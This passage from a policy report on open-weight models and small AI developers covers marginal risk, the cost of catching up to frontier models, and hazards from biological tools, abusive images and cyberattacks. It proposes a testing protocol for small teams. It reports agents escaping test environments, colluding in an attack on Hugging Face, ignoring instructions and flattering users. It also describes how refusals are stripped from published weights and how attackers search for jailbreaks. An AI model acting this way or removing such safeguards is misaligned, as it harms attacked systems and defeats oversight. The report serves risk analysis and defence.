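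The EU's exclusion of non-commercial open-source software offers a simpler compromise. Few hobbyists could pay a large award anyway, which limits what victims lose. But Gomes points out that liability mainly motivates commercial developers and does not address non-commercial misuse. A hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model under a pseudonym would have little reason to worry about a lawsuit even without the exclusion.

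## How dangerous a small developer's model can be

Supporters of the four views disagree first about how much harm a small developer's model could do. The evidence is different for biological weapons, abusive images and cyberattacks, so a single answer for AI risk as a whole would be misleading.

Most small developers modify models that someone else trained, so a capable small team can start from roughly the level of the best open-weight model. The companies that publish these models are hard to classify by size. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, puts the Chinese developer Z.ai's 2025 revenue at 105 million dollars. That is well below the 500-million-dollar threshold in the American state laws, yet investors valued the company at about 65 billion dollars in July 2026. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish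 the weights of highly capable systems.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into company networks. Twenty succeed with ordinary hacking tools, and 50 succeed once they also use the best model they can already download. If a new model raises the number to 55, its marginal risk is five break-ins a year, even though people using it commit all 55.

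The result depends on what was really available before. A closed model may have had the same ability for months, but it isn't an alternative for a criminal if it refuses to help and its developer closes suspicious accounts. Small increases also add up. Ten releases that each add five break-ins would raise the number from 50 to 100. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without tracking and testing in advance, people may not realise that models have crossed a dangerous threshold until after they have been released and misused.

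A modified model's risk is naturally compared with the original's. A developer who uploads a version that no longer refuses harmful requests adds nothing to what the model knows, and a skilled criminal could have removed the refusals at almost no cost. The added harm comes from people who lack the skill or patience to do that themselves. But if the developer also teaches the model something dangerous, the added risk could be much larger.

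### The gap in general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. The gap is six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

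The true gap is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't release all their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

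CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself. It found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A gap of four to eight months fits all this evidence reasonably well, but that gap applies to the best open-weight models. Most small developers' own models are further behind.

### What it costs to catch up

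Reaching a level of ability second is much cheaper than reaching it first. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored almost the same the following January, 148 against 150, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about an eleventh of the compute. At the chip speed and price used earlier, Kimi's training run would cost

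5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.45 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 4 million chip-hours, and so about 8 million dollars.

| Route | Example | Approximate cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, first to reach the level | GPT-5 | 92 million dollars |
| Training from scratch, five months later | Kimi K2.5 | 8 million dollars |
| Fine-tuning a published model | 70 billion parameters, a billion tokens | Under 600 dollars |
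| Learning from another model's answers | s1, a 2025 experiment | About 14 dollars |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and data, which can cost several times as much as the final run. They still matter for the law, because Kimi K2.5's training compute is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer.

In the s1 experiment, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a Qwen model on a thousand questions with worked answers from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, cost about 14 dollars, and roughly doubled the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest. That price covers only the fine-tuning. Nearly all of the model's knowledge came from training that Alibaba had already paid for, and the examples mainly taught it to reason for longer before answering.

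A larger training effort can add more capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run. Some of this training rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's score for exploiting flaws more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. The company delayed publishing the weights because of the risk, the article reports.

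Z.ai has far more chips and engineers than a typical startup, and the cost of this training is unclear. But a small company that trains a coding agent in the same way could also make it better at hacking than intended, and would need to test its hacking ability to notice.

### Biological weapons

Two kinds of model could help someone make a biological weapon. A language model can explain published research and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A specialised biological tool can design a protein or predict how a virus might mutate, but its user usually has to understand the output. Harvard's Belfer Center considers help from language models, combined with open-source biological tools, the most immediate danger because it replaces knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

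For the specialised tools, the best survey is the Global Risk Index that RAND produced in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its assessors rated tools by how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature the technology was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results for 57 leading tools:

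- Thirteen were "Red", meaning high concern. Several could do things like predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.
- Fifteen were "Amber" and needed an individual follow-up.
- The remaining 29 caused less concern.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, states that eight of the 13 most worrying tools (61.5%) are fully open source. It also cites an Epoch AI count in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

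According to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. A Red rating measures potential for misuse, but the same ability may be valuable in medicine. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, stresses that models which speed up vaccine research could also help someone design a pathogen or get around existing treatments.

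Many biological tools come from universities and research institutes, and compute thresholds suit them badly. Evo 2, a model of DNA led by the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was a forty-fifth of the threshold in the American state laws. It was above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but Evo 2 wouldn't normally count as one because it produces DNA sequences, not language or images. Its developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, which no compute rule would have required.

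Language models now make these tools easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI companies, is most concerned about tools that help with design, engineering or experiment planning, particularly when an AI agent operates them (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). The agent might supply the expertise that the user lacks, and testing the language model or the biological tool alone could miss this.

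CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence that the model refuses less often, but not that it can give accurate help. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can remove refusals from open-weight models quickly and cheaply, so how often such a model refuses matters less.

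The most direct evidence on marginal risk is fairly reassuring. In a trial by the research group Active Site, 153 people with little biology experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, while the others could use only the internet. About 5% of those with the models and 7% of those without them completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

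That trial is strong evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not turn a beginner into a virologist. It provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026, agents that operate biological tools, or trained biologists who need help with one difficult step. Many biosecurity specialists worry most about these trained biologists, who are also more likely than beginners to benefit from an open-source design tool.

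### Abusive images

Small developers' models already cause harm through sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They base this partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed.

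The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The number rose partly because better video generators became widely available. Where analysts looked may also have contributed. The count is a minimum because it covers only material the IWF found and confirmed. It doesn't show how many of the videos came from open-weight models.

The marginal risk is high here because a person with no artistic skill can make realistic images of a particular child from ordinary photographs, which was barely possible before these models existed. The main closed image generators try to block such requests, so they are a poor substitute. The modifier's work also adds a lot to the risk, since a general image model may produce poor results until someone trains it on abusive material or on pictures of the victim.

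A new model of a particular person can add harm even though many of these tools already exist, because there may have been no model of that victim before. One more general pornography model plausibly makes little difference. A consumer computer is enough to make a model of a particular person, so for this hazard a developer's size and a model's training compute are almost useless as signs of danger.

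### Cyberattack

Governments repeatedly tested the hacking ability of open-weight models in 2026, and it improved quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

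One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Results from this and other simulations show rapid progress, although the simulations differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Leading closed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 |
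| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Step 17 on average; finished once in ten attempts | Step 28.5; the best finished six or seven times in ten |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 13 attacks with several stages | Completed three at least once | Still ahead |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Doing Life, a small company network | Finished three times in ten | Claude Mythos 5 finished twice in ten |

The Kimi K3 results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The GLM-5.3 result comes from the security firm Irregular and was the best it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese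 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

By December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, one of the most restricted closed models. Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, so the two are close, but the difference is too small to show that Kimi is better. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about 42 dollars. Neither model took over AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the ability available to everyone has risen. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so defenders had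 about five months' warning.

None of these simulated networks includes people who notice an intruder and respond. The tests therefore show that a model could attack a small, badly defended organisation, but not that it could get into a well-guarded bank. Many clinics, schools and town halls are closer to the small organisation than to the bank.

Another experiment used real software, the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix, find the flaw and attack people who haven't yet received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Skilled hackers have long done this by hand, but the model makes it cheaper and available to more people.

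There is little evidence yet about how much this has increased real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found open-source AI agents. This shows that attackers are using such tools, but the attack might have succeeded without them.

The same models also help defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, warn that the model makes malicious hackers considerably more capable but accept that it can also help people secure their systems. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI independently rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

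The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is right about hospitals, but a large software company that patches its own servers may gain more from such models than it loses.

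The first open-weight model at a new level of capability adds substantial risk, because criminals had no comparable model that would reliably help them. The next model at the same level adds much less. A startup that fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro for customer service hardly changes what hackers can do, but one that trains it further to exploit software flaws might. This is a reason to test the original model before its weights are public, and to test modified versions only when the changes concern security or greatly improve the model's work as an agent.

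### Incidents at the largest laboratories

The most serious AI agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 came from large laboratories. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. In the Hugging Face case, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

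No small developer has disclosed anything comparable. This supports concentrating on the largest companies, which have the most capable models, often run them before anyone else has tested them, and give them a lot of computing power.

Part of the difference may be that small developers are less likely to notice an incident. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done because it had records and staff to read them, and it was under pressure to publish. A hobbyist whose agent got into someone else's server might never find out. Open-weight models can behave this way too. Independent researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

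Nor is the number of agents an obstacle for long. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost 46 dollars. Running 1,200 such attempts would cost

1,200 × 46 ≈ 55,000 dollars

and with the cheaper DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 1,400 dollars. A funded startup could afford either. The incidents at large laboratories are thus better evidence about where accidents have happened so far than about where they will happen once models of that ability are four to seven months older and freely available. They also tell us little about deliberate misuse, for which the criminal's choice of model matters more than the developer's carefulness.

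### What the evidence supports for each hazard

| Hazard | Best reading of the evidence | Measurement that would settle more |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Some small teams' design tools are a serious concern; no proof that open-weight models have given beginners much practical help | Laboratory trials with current agents and biological tools, using harmless organisms, for beginners and trained biologists separately |
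| Abusive images | Serious harm now, mostly from cheap modified models | Records of which model made each confirmed image or video, before and after a platform removes a model |
| Cyberattack | Published models can attack weak networks, and small teams inherit that ability | Tests against active defenders; investigations that identify the model used in real attacks |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | Worst known cases at large laboratories; small developers' record largely unknown | Incidents per million hours of agent use, with the same reporting rules for everyone |

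The biological trials are the most urgent, because a late discovery could do the most harm there and the existing trial used models that are now more than a year old. RAND's planned observatory would keep ratings of biological tools up to date, but expert ratings can't replace an experiment in which people try to do the work.

According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the cyberattack abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. Before then, researchers could count how many real attacks involve AI and record which models the attackers chose. If most attackers use stolen accounts on closed models, releasing weights would matter less than the test scores suggest. If attackers instead move to each new open-weight model within weeks, a developer's decision whether to publish would be one of the few remaining chances to prevent harm.

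## What safety testing a small team can do

Any testing requirement for small teams would apply mainly before release, while the developer still controls the model. Whether it would be reasonable depends on what a few people can test, what the testing costs and how much a good result proves.

### A minimum protocol

Suppose the two-person company that fine-tuned an open-weight model to advise on medicine doses wants to test it before selling it to care homes. A minimum protocol has eight steps.

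1. State the intended use. The company writes down who should use the model and for what. The dosing adviser might be meant for trained carers looking after adults, and not for children or injected drugs. Without this statement, nobody can say which answers count as failures.

2. List the hazards. The founders and a pharmacist write down what could go wrong, such as a tenfold overdose or a confident answer about a drug the model knows nothing about. They include misuse, such as a request for a fatal dose. They also decide how many failures of each kind they would tolerate before they see any results.

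3. Run public test sets. There are plenty to choose from. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 published in three years for AI agents alone. They are cheap to run but easy to misread. On one popular multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing at random would score 25%.

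4. Compare the model with the original. The company puts the same questions to the model it downloaded and to its own version, to see what the fine-tuning made worse. When O'Brien and colleagues trained some models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, the defences they had added after the main training quickly stopped working.

5. Have outsiders probe it. People who didn't build the model spend a day or so trying to make it fail. At least one should know the subject, and another should be good at tricking language models.

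6. Write down results and limits. The record identifies the exact version, the tests, the failures and whatever nobody tested. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a "safety card" that would also name the original model and any other model whose output went into the training. The next developer to build on the model could then see where its behaviour came from.

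7. Release in stages. The company might start with one care home where a nurse checks every dose, then add others. A developer that intends to publish weights can first offer the model through its own website and watch how people use it.

8. Take reports and correct faults. Users need somewhere to report bad answers, and someone has to read the reports. Every correction changes the model, so the company repeats its tests each time.

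The last step is much easier for a developer that runs the model itself. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer that has published its weights can only take the file down and offer a better one. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks this is worth doing because it slows the spread of the faulty version.

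### Hours and money

The table gives a rough budget for the dosing company's first release. It assumes staff time costs $60 an hour and outside specialists cost $120 an hour. The company writes 300 questions of its own, at four minutes each, and puts them to both models. A pharmacist then spends a minute and a half on each of the 600 answers.

| Work | Staff hours | Specialist hours | Cost in dollars |
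|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | 4 | 0 | 240 |
| List the hazards | 8 | 4 | 960 |
| Run public test sets | 12 | 0 | 720 |
| Write 300 questions and compare the two models | 20 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Outside probing by three people | 4 | 24 | 3,120 |
| Write down results and limits | 8 | 0 | 480 |
| Supervise a staged release | 12 | 0 | 720 |
| Total | 68 | 43 | 9,240 |

Renting chips to run the tests would probably add less than 100 dollars. Reading users' reports for two hours a week would cost about 6,200 dollars a year. After each retraining, the pharmacist would have to mark 300 new answers, which would cost 900 dollars. The real total could easily be half or twice as much, depending mainly on what the specialists charge.

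A company that sells medical software can afford this, although it costs about fifteen times as much as the computing for a typical fine-tuning run. It is a lot to ask of a hobbyist, who even with volunteer specialists would give up 68 hours for a model that, like most on Hugging Face, may never reach 200 downloads.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the dosing adviser gives no dangerous answers to its 300 questions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent questions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean result became a one-in-twenty fluke:

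(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. If care homes ask the adviser 50,000 questions a year, the result is compatible with as many as 500 dangerous answers.

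| Clean tests | Failure rates ruled out | Dangerous answers still possible in 50,000 | Cost of marking in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 10% | 5,000 | 90 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 500 | 900 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 50 | 9,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 5 | 90,000 |

A small team can therefore rule out a model that is often dangerous, but it can't run enough tests to show that failures are extremely rare. The company would do better to add a separate safeguard, such as ordinary software that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for each drug.

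The formula also assumes that the questions resemble those carers will ask, that they are independent of one another, and that the marking is accurate. Three hundred questions made by rewording 30 originals provide little more evidence than the 30 alone. If the pharmacist misses a fifth of the dangerous answers, finding none in 300 tests rules out only rates above 1.25%.

One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The company might then correct that answer and get a clean result on the same 300 questions. That doesn't bring the bound back down to 1%, because the company has adjusted the model to suit those questions. To lower the bound, it needs to test the model on new questions.

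Comparisons with the original model have similar limits. Suppose the original fails two questions and the fine-tuned version fails six different ones. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Twelve failures against two would be hard to attribute to chance. A small test set can therefore reveal serious damage from fine-tuning but will often miss slight damage.

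### Why deliberate attack breaks the assumption

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker can find by searching. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 makes a model explain something it should refuse to explain. A random test of 300 phrasings would miss the failure 99.7% of the time. Ordinary users would rarely encounter it either, but an attacker can have a program try phrasings until one works. The attacker, and anyone they share that phrasing with, can then get the explanation almost every time.

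Attackers can also make the same request repeatedly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. A test that allows one attempt would miss most of that ability. Hundreds of attempts might get an intruder on a live network detected, but they wouldn't expose someone searching for flaws in a downloaded program.

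Having outsiders try to break the model is a better guide to deliberate misuse than asking it random questions, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate like 3/n. If three people fail to break the model in a day, a fourth might still succeed in an hour. And when the weights are public, attackers can change the model itself, so how often the released version refuses may have no bearing on the version they use.

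### How long safeguards last after publication

In May 2026 the Financial Times published a test it had carried out with Alice, an AI safety company. The newspaper used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In the report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the software's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

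The download figures come from someone who stands to gain from large numbers, and the test didn't establish whether the altered models' answers were accurate. But the test is strong evidence that a refusal built into published weights delays a determined person by only minutes. Google called this a known problem for all open models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a startup that makes a business of offering GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards.

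Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same safeguards, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. An attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a safeguard that only its inventor has tested.

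Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, and several would make a testing law hard to write. Researchers don't know which kinds of tampering a test must include, and a model that withstands one kind may fail against another. Nobody has an affordable way to test thousands of derivatives. Fine-tuning or compression can make the hidden marks that identify a model undetectable, so an investigator may be unable to prove which model a dangerous derivative came from.

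They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 had reported. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after malicious fine-tuning, and none mentioned training it to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some may have done more than they reported. Still, the developers include Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, so a law requiring tamper-proof safeguards from a startup would demand something that companies this large haven't shown they can build.

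### Testing for the worst case

A developer can instead ask how dangerous its model would be if someone removed the safeguards. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before its release in 2025. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could change the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To make it more capable in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes for it to find. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

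The altered model's biology scores rose substantially. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse than o3 on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model with a browser. The hacking training made little difference, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

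OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model was below its "High" level. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

This is the most thorough test of its kind that a developer has described for an open-weight model, but it has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. They warn that even small open models could eventually reach the High level if progress continues.

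A two-person company can't spend a million dollars attacking its own product. It may not need to, because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A much cheaper test would be to run the dangerous-ability questions on a version that doesn't refuse and can search the web. This would miss some of what an expert attacker could achieve, but it would be far more informative than counting refusals. An outside evaluator could make the altered version and store it securely so that the small team doesn't have to.

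### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. A program flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In the more selective version of the filter, a small model then decided which flagged documents from the last phase of training to remove. The stricter version, without this second step, removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase.

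The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. This largely failed, which gave the filtered models the tenfold advantage over later defences that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

The price of computing power wouldn't stop an attacker from going further. Each of these attacks took 17 hours on two chips, which costs about 70 dollars at two dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material could be the bigger obstacle. The harmless stand-in they used came from a project that cost more than 200,000 dollars, and dangerous material would be harder to collect.

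The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information when given a passage containing the answer, as might happen when a model can search the web. Another defence blocked this, but no tested model withstood the passage combined with fine-tuning. However, an attacker who already has the right passage may need less help from the model.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, but the model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict. The two findings are compatible, because halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than trying to remove every relevant document. Filtering also seems to work for precise technical facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. One academic told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful material might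 be too naive to notice malicious use. That worry is reasonable for a closed model, but an attacker who has the weights can remove such caution anyway.

Filtering is affordable for a startup that trains its own models. O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, which at two dollars an hour comes to

36 × 80 × 2 ≈ 5,800 dollars

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 31 times as much data. If the cost of filtering grew in proportion, filtering that data would cost about $180,000, less than 1% of what Arcee spent on its 2025 models. A team that only fine-tunes can't filter the original training data, but it can choose a model whose developer filtered it.

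### What developers document and test in practice

Most small developers write little about safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 1,253 models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest models. A keyword search narrowed their descriptions to 521, and another language model judged that 60 of those documented anything about safety. That is less than 5% of the collection, although the judging model will have made some mistakes.

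Surveys covering all of Hugging Face had similar results. Developers there describe their models on a page called a model card. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that about 86% of 450,000 cards mentioned no risks in July 2024. The other 64,000 or so had a section on risk, but *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), apparently using the same cards, found nothing substantive in 85% of those sections. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards.

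More popular models have longer cards, but these often contain little about testing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to read the records of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and found that information on limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing. The tool may have missed warnings in ordinary text. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety terms and found them in 75%. On safety, many cards contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of how it had been tested. Among these 500 models, those with more downloads weren't better documented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered design and performance, but few described safety tests in depth.

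*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out that researchers did most of this work before the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act applied, so documentation may have improved since. A developer may also test a model without publishing anything about the tests.

Surveys suggest that many teams test very informally. Of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 70% left testing to developers as a side task, 26% had no explicit criteria for a good result, and 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), three-quarters of the teams studied in detail had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. These surveys cover whether products work, not whether they are safe, but a team that can't tell whether an update improved its product is unlikely to notice if the update made it more dangerous.

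Small developers can't learn much about safety testing from the best-known agents either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, many of them from large or highly valued companies. It found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer, who may be a small firm with no test set.

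### Shared testing services

Free software already reduces the work of safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running safety tests, and the non-profit EleutherAI maintains a similar tool that O'Brien and colleagues used. A competent programmer can use either to run a standard test in an afternoon. Neither tool determines which hazards matter for the dosing company or what score is good enough.

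The institute has also published a checklist for releasing open-weight models. Its researchers consider filtering the training data and a "full-access audit" especially important. In such an audit, outsiders receive the weights and can try altering the model. Small teams will struggle to get one from a government institute, because these institutes concentrate on the most capable models.

A shared service could be simpler. SecureBio's four biology tests run automatically, so most of the cost is in writing the questions rather than testing each additional model. A public body could pay for such tests, keep the questions secret and let small developers submit their models' weights for a score. Secrecy would prevent developers from training on the answers and keep hazardous questions from being published. Wallace and colleagues had to block every website they could find with solutions to their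 hacking puzzles so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

If each run cost 500 dollars, testing 730 derivatives a year, or one in a hundred of the new Qwen models, would cost 365,000 dollars, a small sum for a government. The service would have to protect the weights of models that weren't yet public and would need specialists to interpret borderline scores.

The EU's regulatory sandboxes offer more personal help. They would suit the dosing company, which has one product and a clear group of users and could agree a testing plan with an authority. But they can't serve many firms. If each of the 27 member states' sandboxes took 20 firms a year, they would reach 540 a year. They are also a poor fit for a hobbyist who uploads weights without knowing who will use them or how.

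The cheapest help would still be for upstream developers such as Alibaba to test their models with the refusals removed and publish the results.

### When a test should be compulsory

Requiring a test by law makes sense if the test is usually right and a bad result changes what the developer may do. Tests of the dosing adviser meet that standard fairly well. A pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose, and the company can fix the fault or hold the product back. The testing costs about 9,000 dollars, which is little compared with the cost of one serious injury. EU law is due to require this kind of testing for medical software from August 2028.

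Refusal tests are worth requiring for a finished chatbot because they protect ordinary users who never try to bypass the safeguards. They are of little use as a condition for publishing weights, because someone could remove the refusals the day the weights are published.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to judge because very few small developers' models are likely to have such abilities. Suppose 73 of the 73,000 Qwen derivatives uploaded in a year are truly dangerous. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag

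73 × 0.9 ≈ 66 dangerous models

72,927 × 0.05 ≈ 3,646 harmless ones

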